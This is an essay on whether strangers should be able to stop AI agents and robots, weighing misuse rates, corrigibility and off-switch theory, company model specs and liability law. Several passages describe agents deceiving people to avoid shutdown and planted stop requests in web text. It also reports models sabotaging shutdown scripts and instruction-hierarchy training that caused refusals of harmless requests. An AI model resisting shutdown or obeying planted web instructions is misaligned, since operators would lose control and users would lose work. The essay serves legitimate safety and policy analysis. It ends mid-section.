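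Halting an agent partway through a task can cause harm that the person who halted it is unlikely to hear about. Suppose an agent is paying a tenant's rent, and a stranger halts it after it has sent the money but before it has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it may pay again. Many payment services reduce this risk by letting the sender attach a unique reference, so that a repeated request does not move the money twice. If the stranger halts the agent earlier, after it has moved the money out of savings but before it has paid the landlord, the tenant may miss the deadline.

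Repairs can be even harder to interrupt safely. An agent might be replacing a stolen password on a clinic's appointment database. It changes the password on the database, then gives the new one to each program that needs it. If someone halts the agent between these steps, the receptionists can't open the appointment book. The agent may have looked suspicious to an outsider because it was changing passwords.

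The same problem affects robots. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own. A robot arm that stops while carrying a heavy part may leave it hanging over someone. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points during testing, comparing its behaviour with an already approved exit plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the machine's moving parts.

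Software developers could test stop requests in much the same way. For most tasks, the plan might be for the agent to finish or undo its current step and then pause. But it shouldn't finish a step that is itself harmful. If a bystander sees an agent about to send a pensioner's savings to a fraudster, the agent should stop before the payment goes out.

### Harassment, protest and extortion

A person who can stop a car can also trap its passenger. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another passenger left helpless and in danger while vandals attacked the car. Neither incident required a formal stop power, because Waymo's cars already stop for people in front of them. But if bystanders had a right to keep a robotaxi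 still, harassers would have an excuse, and remote staff might hesitate to drive the passenger away.

Protesters have used the same caution for political ends. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the traffic-cone video, encouraged San Franciscans to immobilise Waymo and Cruise cars this way. California's utilities regulator was about to decide whether to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, and the activists wanted it to refuse. The regulator approved the expansion in August.

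The cone was a cheap way to stop a robotaxi, did little or no damage and could be undone in seconds. But the activists, like the residents who blocked cars in Santa Monica, stopped cars whether or not a particular one was causing trouble, in their case because they opposed a policy. They complained, with reason, that robotaxis blocked buses and fire engines, but a car immobilised in a traffic lane can block them too.

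Some people obstruct robots for fun. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 13 days and interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused it. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Dražen Brščić and colleagues had a robot move towards adults when children were likely to abuse it. A fine would do little to deter a six-year-old, so a stop button on a delivery robot may need some other protection against play, such as the alarmed cover on an escalator's stop button.

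Stopping machines could also be profitable. Someone might demand money from a delivery company to leave its robots alone, or a restaurant might keep stopping a rival's deliveries at dinner time. The use of copyright notices shows that these worries are realistic. In 2019, YouTube sued a man in Nebraska whom it accused of sending false copyright notices against gamers' videos and demanding payment to withdraw them. He settled for $25,000 and apologised. In an older study of notices sent to Google, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found that more than half of the demands to remove links from its search results came from businesses targeting apparent competitors, though not all of those demands were false.

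The people most eager to stop an autonomous guard are usually the ones it guards against. A burglar would benefit if any stranger could pause a security robot, and a fraudster would benefit from halting the agent that checks a bank's payments. Wikipedia already lets only administrators switch off its main anti-vandalism bot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units. But the regulation also requires the machinery to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time, so a thief might halt it by jamming the radio. Lawmakers could exempt autonomous guards from a public stop power, but operators would then have a reason to describe any robot with a camera as a security robot.

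### How often people misuse similar controls

Judging by fire alarms, honest errors are far more common than malice. Roughly 40% of the incidents fire services in England have attended in recent years were false fire alarms, according to official statistics. Faulty or oversensitive equipment caused about two-thirds of these. Nearly all the rest were raised by people acting in good faith, and only about 3% of false alarms were malicious calls, so people's honest mistakes outnumbered malicious calls by about ten to one.

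The comparison with fire alarms holds quite well for a frightened pedestrian who misjudges a robot. It is weaker for people who resent the machine, because few people resent fire stations. A fire alarm also brings trained firefighters, who can check what is wrong before they do anything drastic, whereas a stop button acts immediately and the nearest person who can check may be in another city.

Train brakes show how much damage a few determined people can do. In 2019, New York police arrested a man whom they suspected of pulling emergency brakes on the subway in dozens of incidents that had delayed hundreds of trains, because each stopped train held up those behind it. A robotaxi stopped on a narrow street can also block the traffic behind it, though on a smaller scale, while a delivery robot stopped on a wide pavement usually delays only its own delivery. The comparison is also imperfect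 because a person who pulls a train brake is inside the transit system and often on camera, while someone who stops a robot can walk away.

Copyright takedown is perhaps the closest comparison for software agents, because a private person can get someone else's material removed before any court has considered the complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined this system in the United States, partly through a sample of about 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013. Copyright Evidence's summary of early results, *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, reports that 4.2% of the requests targeted the wrong content, which would be about 4.5 million requests over the six months. By a separate measure, 28.9% of requests had features that cast doubt on the claim, though many of those claims may have been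 valid.

Google removed the material in 97.5% of cases, and almost no notice received a substantive examination. Urban and colleagues found that both automated systems and people made mistakes. According to Copyright Evidence, the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying the work, while notices from smaller rightsholders more often rested on a weak claim. More recent figures from YouTube suggest that abuse is more common when anyone can file a request. In the first half of 2021, abusive requests affected more than 8% of the videos that people tried to remove through its public form. The rate was far lower for tools restricted to approved rightsholders.

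These rates would not apply to a button on a pavement robot, which a person has to walk up to and press. They are more relevant to an online form for halting software agents, where one person could use a program to submit thousands of requests. A supplier that fears liability might find it cheaper to halt every agent than to investigate each request.

### Eight right stops and a thousand wrong ones

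A small rate of wrong stops can still produce a great many of them, because most encounters with machines are harmless. Suppose people in a large city meet delivery robots a million times a day, and ten of those encounters are dangerous. Bystanders stop the robot in 80% of the dangerous encounters and wrongly stop it in 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow:

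right stops = 10 × 0.8 = 8

wrong stops = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

wrong stops for each right one = 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125

More than 99% of the stops are therefore wrong, even though bystanders leave the robot alone in 99.9% of harmless encounters. The power is worth having only if preventing one harm is worth more than the cost of 125 wrong stops. (The 4.2% error rate for copyright requests is not comparable with the 0.1% here, because it is a share of the requests people sent, not of all the material they could have complained about.)

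Whether 125 is too many depends on how much harm each wrong stop does. If each one delays a delivery by two minutes, 125 of them add up to a little over four hours. Most people would accept that delay to prevent a broken leg, but not to prevent a scuffed shoe.

Besides causing delay, a wrong stop occasionally does serious harm. During San Francisco's power cut, there were 1,593 stops, and the city documented three cases in which stalled cars obstructed the fire department's work. At that rate, 1,000 wrong stops a day would obstruct about two emergency responses, compared with eight harms prevented. This is only a crude estimate for robotaxis, because the city was unusually busy with emergencies that day, its records were incomplete, and many of the stops happened close together. Wrongly stopped delivery robots on pavements would probably cause much less harm.

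An operator who answers quickly can considerably reduce the number of wrong stops for each harm prevented. When the robot stops, an employee could look through its cameras, speak to the person and, if the stop was wrong, send the robot on its way within seconds. If employees cancel 90% of the 1,000 wrong stops before they cause any real delay, 100 remain. If they also mistakenly cancel one of the eight right stops, that leaves about 14 wrong stops for each harm prevented. If calls go unanswered, as many did during the power cut, the figure goes back to 125.

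A shorter pause reduces the damage from each wrong stop. Suppose an ordinary wrong stop lasts 20 minutes because someone has to come and restart the robot, and a new rule lets the robot continue after two minutes unless somebody renews the stop. If there are still 1,000 wrong stops and damage is proportional to time, each does a tenth as much damage. The power then breaks even when preventing one harm is worth 12.5 of the old wrong stops. But a short pause may end too soon. If half the dangers return when the robot moves off, the power prevents only four harms, and the break-even point rises to 25.

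A penalty for misuse helps little when few wrong stops are malicious. If the malicious share is the same as for false fire alarms, about 100 of the 1,000 wrong stops are malicious. A fine that deters three-quarters of those leaves 925 wrong stops, or about 116 for each right one. But if the fine also deters a quarter of the people who act in good faith, 700 wrong stops and six right ones remain. The ratio is almost unchanged at about 117, and two more people a day get hurt. A fine would be more useful where malice is common. If half of the wrong stops were malicious, and the fine deterred three-quarters of those and no one acting in good faith, the ratio would fall to about 78.

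| Arrangement | Right stops | Wrong stops | Break-even, in 20-minute wrong stops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No safeguards | 8 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Operator cancels 90% of wrong stops and one right one | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Two-minute pause | 8 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Two-minute pause, but half the dangers return | 4 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Fine deters three-quarters of malicious stops | 8 | 925 | 116 |
| Fine also deters a quarter of honest stops | 6 | 700 | 117 |

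The result depends most on how common danger is. If 1,000 of the million encounters were dangerous instead of ten, bystanders would make 800 right stops and about 1,000 wrong ones, or about 1.25 wrong stops for each right one. A public stop control therefore makes more sense on a machine with a record of hurting people than on one that rarely does. It also makes more sense where bystanders can recognise the danger, because a robot rolling towards a child is easier to judge than a program changing passwords. The assumed error rate of 0.1% would be far too low for a stop text on a web page, since the texts in the KILLBENCH tests prevented most harmless GPT-5.2 agents from finishing their work.

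## Should an agent obey a stop request from a stranger?

A stop request to a software agent works only if the agent acts on it, so developers have to decide whose requests it should obey. The main theories of stoppable agents assume that the person asking is the agent's maker or owner.

### Whose correction corrigibility covers

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must make sure its programmers can still stop it after it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

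If an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and it scores less when it is off, it has a reason to stay on. It could therefore fail these requirements without having anything like a fear of death. Its programmers could award it points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right number is hard to find. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points, shutting down on request is worth 2, and the programmers are about to press the button. The agent would gain by stopping them, perhaps by deceiving them, as long as it lost fewer than 8 points in doing so. If shutting down were worth 15 points, the agent would gain by provoking them into pressing the button.

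Soares and colleagues examine a technique called utility indifference, which tries to make the two outcomes equally valuable. If someone presses the button, the agent gets its score for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then has no reason to give anything up to prevent the press, and it still shuts down when the press comes. But it also has no reason to make any effort to ensure that machines it builds obey the button. And it may arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the plan is worth 10 under the formula. Soares and colleagues found no method that met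 all their requirements and left the problem open.

Strangers barely appear in this theory. Soares and colleagues mention people near the agent only when they ask whether an agent constructing a building should immediately let go of its heavy machinery when told to stop, which might endanger anyone nearby. They consider that a stop could hurt bystanders, but not that bystanders might want to request one.

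Giving strangers a stop button would make the incentive problem more pressing. An agent that loses points when it stops would have a reason to avoid or mislead everyone who could press the button, not just a few programmers. An agent that gains points by stopping could provoke a passer-by into pressing it more easily than an engineer who knows how the agent works. Today's language-model agents do not follow a single explicit scoring formula, so these results are warnings about incentives and cannot be used to predict how a particular agent will behave.

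### Interruptions that only the owner can trigger

A learning agent may also adapt to interruptions in ways nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. By a simple calculation, the outdoor job then averages 0.5, less than the indoor job, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner thinks the outdoor work matters more.

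A delivery robot could learn from strangers in the same way. If people on one street keep stopping it, it may start to avoid that street. This would be useful if the pavement were too narrow for the robot. But if a few teenagers just enjoyed pressing the stop button, the street's residents would lose their deliveries.

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to keep learning as if nobody will interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods already allow this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so it needs a small change. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the agent explores enough to learn, which means that during training it must sometimes carry on after someone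 has pressed the button. A company would have to finish that stage well away from the public.

A safely interruptible robot would learn nothing from the teenagers' stops or from justified ones, so the operator would have to review the stops and decide whether the robot should change its route.

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not "by anyone at any time". One signal they mention is a digitally signed message, which lets the agent verify that the sender holds a secret key. If only the owner has the key, pranksters and competitors cannot stop the agent, but neither can a pedestrian in its path. A signature also shows only who sent the message, not whether the agent should stop, and the pedestrian may be better able than the owner to judge that.

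Designers can reserve the stop signal for the owner, but the mathematics does not require it. They write the rule that triggers an interruption, and in one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the rule automatically interrupts a robot when it reaches the edge of a cliff. A designer could add a button that anyone can press as another trigger in the same rule.

### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

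In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave agents a different reason to accept a stop. A robot considering an act can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for that person, but it doesn't know how good the act would be. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person does know, and switching off is worth zero.

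Call the act's value to the person *U*. The person allows the act if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so

value of acting = average of *U*

value of deferring = average of *U*, counting every negative value as zero

Deferring can therefore never be worse than acting, and it is better whenever the act might turn out to be either good or bad. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

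acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

deferring = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 points because the person prevents the bad acts and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this gain: the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person is at least somewhat rational. A robot that is certain the act is good gains nothing by asking. Designers therefore have reason to worry about overconfident agents, since an agent that is wrongly certain would place no value on an off switch.

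### Putting a stranger at the off switch

In the basic model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person holding the switch is also the person the robot serves. They mention adding a second person as a possible extension. A stranger may know less about the robot's action and may not want what is best for everyone it affects.

Suppose the robot lets a randomly chosen stranger decide, and a share *q* of strangers are well informed and well meaning. Deferring to one of these strangers is worth 7. Deferring to any other stranger is worth 0 if they all stop everything, so deferring to a random stranger is worth 7*q* on average. This is better than acting, which is worth 1, when *q* is more than 1/7.

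Malicious strangers are much more damaging. If the remaining 1 − *q* of strangers stop only good acts and let the bad ones through, deferring to them is worth 0.3 × −20 = −6. The average value of deferring is then 7*q* − 6(1 − *q*), or 13*q* − 6, which exceeds 1 only when *q* is more than 7/13.

| What the other strangers do | Value of deferring to them | Share of well-informed, well-meaning strangers needed |
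|---|---:|---:|
| Never stop anything | 1 | Any |
| Stop half of all acts at random | 0.5 | More than 1 in 13 (8%) |
| Stop everything | 0 | More than 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Stop only good acts | −6 | More than 7 in 13 (54%) |

Real agents usually carry on until someone objects, rather than asking a stranger before each act. Whether the agent should then stop depends on how much the objection raises its estimate of the chance that the act is bad. In this example, stopping is better than continuing once that chance exceeds one third. The agent already puts it at 30%, so an objection is enough to justify stopping if strangers are more than 7/6 times as likely to object to a bad act as to a good one. An agent in this much doubt should listen even to fairly unreliable people.

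Most of what a working agent does is less doubtful. If only one act in a thousand is bad, strangers would have to be about 500 times as likely to object to a bad act as to a good one for obeying them to be worthwhile. If strangers who aren't well informed and well meaning stop everything, more than 99.8% of strangers would have to be both. Most stops of delivery robots are wrong for the same reason, since real danger is rare there too.

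A pause needs much weaker evidence than a final stop. Suppose that when a stranger objects, the agent pauses, the operator checks and makes the right decision, and the delay loses half a point. If pausing saves 20 points when the act is bad, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad act is above 2.5%. If one act in a thousand is bad, strangers need to be only about 26 times as likely to object to a bad act as to any other act. The numbers are invented and the example assumes the operator never makes a mistake, but a short pause followed by a competent check will always require less trust in the stranger than a stop that nobody reviews.

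The model leaves out disagreement about whose interests count. The woman in the wheelchair knows that the robot is about to hit her, but she may not know that it is carrying somebody's insulin. She could be right about her own interests and still stop an act that does more good than harm. Conversely, if the developers have given the robot no goal except serving its customer, her injury would not count as part of *U*, and the robot would have no reason to treat her objection as useful information. The off-switch argument supports listening to strangers only if the agent's goals include not harming them.

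### Does a stop request need less authority?

One could argue that an agent should accept a request to stop from almost anyone but take orders to act only from its principals. A driver reversing a van will likewise brake when somebody shouts "stop", before finding out who it is, but won't hand over parcels just because a stranger asks for them. Inaction is usually safer than action, and a short pause is easy to undo. A person who can only stop an agent also can't use it to, say, spend its user's money or read private files.

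This argument holds for most everyday work, but some tasks are too urgent to interrupt. If a robot carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest waits two minutes, that person may die. Stopping can also create danger, as it did when robotaxis blocked emergency crews in San Francisco. And an intruder would want an agent that guards something to stop. So an agent must consider what it is doing before it assumes that stopping is safe.

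A series of stop requests can also amount to an order. Suppose an agent is choosing between five suppliers, and one of them plants stop requests in the public reviews of the other four. If the agent drops every supplier with a stop request in its reviews, it will buy from the one that planted them. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of stop requests that steer it toward what the sender wants.

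Agents that read web pages face this problem constantly, and they may not be able to tell a site's owner from a vandal. The text may also ask for more than a stop, as in "Stop and restore the old version" or "Stop and send your records to this address". The agent could consider the request to stop and ignore the other instructions. A hostile message could then cause only delay and unfinished work, which are generally less serious than stolen data.

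A stop request is also more useful when it gives a reason. If a Wikipedia editor writes that a reference doesn't exist, the agent can look for it, and should stop adding similar ones if it finds nothing. If the editor writes only "stop", the agent has much less to check. The agent can check a complaint without accepting the editor's authority, just as a builder can check a passer-by's report of a gas leak without taking orders from the passer-by.

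An agent should probably treat a stranger's request to stop as evidence that something may be wrong. It should pause if that is safe, check whatever it can, and tell its operator. It should need stronger evidence when the task is urgent or when anyone on the internet could have written the request. It owes a stranger less obedience than it owes its operator, who should be able to stop it without giving a reason.

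### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, or from a document, search result or tool, as information, not commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that they are there but be guided by what its principals want.

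Anthropic wants Claude to care about people who are not its principals. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should therefore take a bystander's stop request into account, but it is not obliged to obey it.

Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and to express any disagreement openly. Bystanders get no comparable power. But the company partly accepts the argument that stopping needs less authority, since it tells Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock riskier behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. It applies this to operators and users, and could extend the reasoning to strangers. It also advises Claude that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive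 action, while recognising that waiting for people can take a lot of time on a long task.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. That is a fair objection to an agent that obeys whichever stranger seems most virtuous, but it does not apply to a narrow rule about pausing, which OpenAI could write into the Spec or an operator could include in its instructions. An agent that followed such a rule would be obeying its principals when it stopped for a stranger.

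The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which compares this version with the August one, explains that OpenAI placed the section at the highest level of the chain of command, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The model must remain corrigible and accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and obey their instructions to pause or abandon a task. It may not hide relevant information from them or evade their monitoring, and it should raise objections through proper channels. The August version already told models not to aim to avoid shutdown, but it had no separate section on these duties.

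The word "authorised" excludes most bystanders, who are protected by other parts of the document. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Under the new version, models should also act with care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These rules give a model a reason to take a bystander's complaint seriously, but the permission presumably comes from the user, so the bystander cannot grant or refuse it.

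OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the highest level of the chain to one that users can explicitly override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the change but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Stricter rules elsewhere in the Spec still forbid many serious harms. But it matters to the woman on the pavement whether the customer or operator can waive a protection meant for her.

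The new version calls for caution towards strangers as well as consideration. Mowshowitz notes that it lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, alongside the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or developers. His earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule already present in the first version, from 2024, that models should treat instructions in quoted text and tool outputs as information. A stop request on a web page would normally fall under such a rule, even if the person who wrote it had an excellent reason.

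These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In the KILLBENCH tests, a plain command on a web page kept nearly all harmless GPT-5.2 agents from finishing their work. Those agents seem to have deferred to strangers much more than one would expect under a rule to treat web text as information.

### Could resisting strangers weaken obedience to operators?

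If developers train agents to ignore stop requests from strangers, the agents might learn that any message telling them to stop is an attack, rather than that strangers lack authority. Their operators would then find it harder to stop them. Even an agent that learned the intended rule could mistake someone with authority for a stranger. An employee on the way to work might press a misbehaving robot's public stop button, or an operator might post a stop request on a wiki page because the normal controls have failed.

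An agent that learns to fight a stop is riskier than one that learns only to ignore it. Blocking a stranger's access to a switch is a skill the agent could use against its operator, and it doesn't learn that skill by ignoring a comment and carrying on. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, and would prefer one that never has the incentive to resist. By the same reasoning, it would be unwise to rely on an agent that actively resists most people but makes an exception for its operator.

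There is little direct evidence on whether an agent trained to resist stop requests from strangers would still obey those from its operator. No published experiment seems to have tested this. KILLBENCH included agents set up to resist external stop signals, but tested only how they responded to those signals.

Two related lines of research suggest that developers should not assume a clean separation. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize instructions from developers and users over text from tools. The model became better at resisting planted instructions, including some kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. Models can therefore learn to distinguish instructions by their source, but the training may also change their behavior in ways developers did not intend.

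The second comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 2025 it reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, in some cases after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The models were less likely to follow that instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message, although developers rank above users in the chain of command. The experiments used older models and did not involve strangers, but they show that where a stop instruction appears can affect whether a model obeys it, in ways that do not match the authority behind the instruction.

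### Does obeying everyone weaken the operator's control?

Two people's requests to stop an agent cannot conflict with each other, unlike their orders to act. If a stranger can also stop the agent, the operator can still stop it whenever they like, but can no longer keep it running when the stranger wants it stopped.

That loss can matter for safety, because correcting an agent often takes more than stopping it. An operator may need to drive a car away from a fire or keep a program running while it restores damaged files. Soares and colleagues include alterations among the corrections a system should accept, and a stranger could interrupt an alteration by stopping the system at the wrong time. An agent that obeyed every stranger would therefore sometimes be harder for its operator to correct. The problem is smaller if the operator can see why the agent stopped and restart it after checking.

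If pranks or stray text halt an agent several times a day, its operator also has a strong reason to make it harder to stop, as TomWikiAssist's operator apparently did after one successful stop. A careful engineer might change only how the agent treats text from strangers, but one in a hurry might tell it never to stop until it has finished, which could also make it slower to respond to the operator.

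## What form could a bystander's stop power take?

A stop power could be as weak as a telephone number on the side of a robot or as strong as a switch that lets any passer-by shut the robot down. The table lists six designs, from weakest to strongest, with one plausible set of terms for each. Under every design, anyone who stops a machine in bad faith should be liable for it, so the column on wrong stops covers only honest mistakes.

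| Design | Trigger | Duration | Who may restart | Record | Who pays for a wrong stop | Who pays for ignoring a justified stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible identity and a contact who must answer | Any complaint | Operator's choice | Operator | Complaint and time of reply | Operator | Operator: a fine for not answering |
| Duty to pause on notice | Notice naming the agent, place and harm | Until the operator has checked | Operator | Notice, findings and decision | Operator | Operator: any harm after the notice arrived |
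| Request to host or platform | Complaint with evidence | Until the host has heard both sides | Host | Complaint, reply and decision | Operator, or the host if it is slow to reinstate the agent | Operator, and the host if it could have acted |
| Stop by trained or appointed people | Emergency, in their judgement | Until they lift it, up to a set limit | The person who ordered it, or a superior | Name, time and reason | The body that appointed them | Operator: the harm, a fine and perhaps its permit |
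| Short pause open to anyone present | Honest and reasonable fear | About two minutes | Operator, after looking | Sensor data from just before and after | Operator | Operator: the harm and a fine |
| Full stop open to anyone | Honest and reasonable fear | Until someone inspects the machine | Operator's staff on the spot | Sensor data and inspection report | Operator | Operator: the harm and a larger fine |

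### From a telephone number to a full stop

If an agent has a visible identity and a contact who must answer, a bystander is entitled to a reply but not to a stop. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Shambaugh and left the agent running for six days, so a reply alone may change little. But an operator that has read a complaint and carries on will struggle to claim in court that it knew nothing. The deadline for replying should depend on the danger. California's 30-second deadline makes sense for a car blocking a fire engine, while a day might be enough for a doubtful edit to an encyclopaedia.

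A duty to pause on notice would require the operator to stop the agent before deciding whether the complaint is right. The pause should cover only the place or task in the complaint. An agent that has been inventing references in an encyclopaedia would stop editing it but could still book its user's train. Before restarting the agent, the operator should have to record what it checked, because it is judging its own case. A competitor could abuse this duty by sending a notice every morning, so a repeat notice about the same conduct should force another pause only if it contains new evidence.

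A request to the host or platform helps when the operator is hiding or refuses to answer. A website can only exclude the agent, but the company that supplies the agent's model or computers may be able to halt it. The main danger is that hosts will be too cautious. If a host has to pay for ignoring justified requests but never for mistaken stops, it will grant nearly all requests, much as Google did with copyright notices. It would face less pressure to do so if it had time to check each request and had to pay for being slow to reinstate an agent after the operator gave a good answer.

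The power to stop an agent could be limited to trained, appointed people, who are more likely to know where it can safely stop and can be held to account because their names are on record. They need not be police officers or firefighters. Station staff, school-crossing wardens and a wiki's administrators could all hold this power over the agents they deal with. The body that appoints them should pay for honest mistakes, since people who might have to pay themselves would hesitate to act. Often, though, no such person will be nearby when a robot starts edging towards a wheelchair.

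A short pause open to anyone deals with that case, but the danger may return if the pause runs out. The robot should therefore wait until one of the operator's employees has looked through its cameras, even if that takes longer than two minutes. This gives the company a reason to staff the line, since its robot can be back at work within seconds if someone answers right away. The record needs only what the robot's sensors picked up around the time the button was pressed, not the name of the person who pressed it.

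A full stop that anyone can trigger suits a machine that is dangerous but can be stopped with almost no disruption, such as a robot mower in a public park. Its blades can injure a child, the mowing can be delayed, and a member of staff can check underneath before restarting it. Few agents are this simple. Someone who shuts down a robotaxi or a program for the rest of the day can't see who else depends on it.

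### Permission first, or stop now and pay later?

Lawyers usually discuss who should pay using terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). When two people's interests conflict, such as one person's wish to make noise and another's wish for silence, the law has to decide whose interest prevails, and that person has an entitlement. A property rule protects an entitlement if other people can take it only by buying it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule protects it less strongly, because someone can take it without the holder's consent but must pay a value set by a court or another public body.

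If a property rule protects the company's interest in keeping its robot moving, the woman in the wheelchair needs the company's permission to stop it, and the company can refuse. Under a liability rule, she can stop the robot without permission and compensate the company afterwards.

Calabresi and Melamed justify liability rules mainly by the cost of bargaining. In their example, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park on land owned by 1,000 people, who each value their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, but the sale may fail because owners hold out for a share of the $2 million difference. Compulsory purchase at a fixed price solves this problem. Accidents are a harder case for bargaining, because a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit.

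The woman on the pavement can't bargain because she has only a few seconds, and the only person who could give permission is in another city. This suggests that the choice between the rules should depend on whether the bystander could reasonably have asked first. If so, the operator can fairly insist on a request. For example, a stranger who doubts a bank's fraud-checking agent has time to telephone the bank, and should not be able to halt the agent before doing so.

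For pollution, Calabresi and Melamed compare four rules, which carry over to a factory and a neighbour as follows:

- The neighbour may forbid the smoke unless the factory buys the neighbour's consent.
- The factory may emit smoke but must pay for the damage.
- The factory may emit smoke freely, and the neighbour must pay it to stop.
- The neighbour may stop the factory but must compensate it.

Legal writers had largely overlooked the rule that makes the neighbour pay to stop the factory. Arizona's Supreme Court applied a very similar rule in the same year, in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb*. The court ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a new housing development but made the developer pay the reasonable cost of moving.

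A power to stop now and pay if wrong combines two of these rules. If the robot was dangerous, the woman owes nothing, like the neighbour who may forbid the smoke. If it was harmless, she owes the company for the delay, like the neighbour who may stop the factory only by paying for it. This is more lenient to her than *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, where the shipowner had to pay even though the crew had acted prudently.

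Charging bystanders for a stop may still be too harsh. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if only the neighbours who act against a polluting factory have to compensate it, the rest get clean air for free, so each has a motive to leave the job to someone else. Similarly, a pedestrian who presses the stop button risks a bill, while everyone behind her shares the benefit. People would probably press it too rarely, and those with little money would press it least.

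The operator should bear the cost when a bystander stops an agent by honest mistake. Calabresi and Melamed recommend putting a cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A pedestrian can do little except guess whether a delivery robot is about to hit her. The company can check the robot's cameras, restart it quickly, and change its route if people on one street keep stopping it. It can also spread the cost over thousands of deliveries. The case is weaker for a hobbyist with one small agent, who might need insurance or a shared fund.

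Someone who stops an agent in bad faith should face a penalty well above the cost of the delay. Otherwise, a restaurant that wanted to sabotage a rival might happily pay $5 for every delivery it delayed. Calabresi and Melamed ask a similar question about theft: why does the law not just charge a thief the value of what he stole? One answer is that thieves do not always get caught. Another is that such a charge would let anyone turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds a further penalty.

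The same reasoning applies to operators who ignore justified stops. Suppose that ignoring a stop saves the operator $20 in staff time and does $100 of harm, but people can prove only one case in ten. If the operator pays only for the harm in proven cases, each ignored stop costs it $10 on average, so it gains $10. It has a financial reason to respond only if each proven case costs it more than $200.

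Operators might also try to get people to sign the power away. A delivery company could have customers promise in its app's terms never to stop one of its robots, and most would accept without reading them. Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement inalienable when the law forbids its holder to give it up by agreement. A bystander's power to make a short emergency stop should probably be inalienable, because it may protect someone other than the customer who accepted the terms.

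### Linking an agent to someone who must answer

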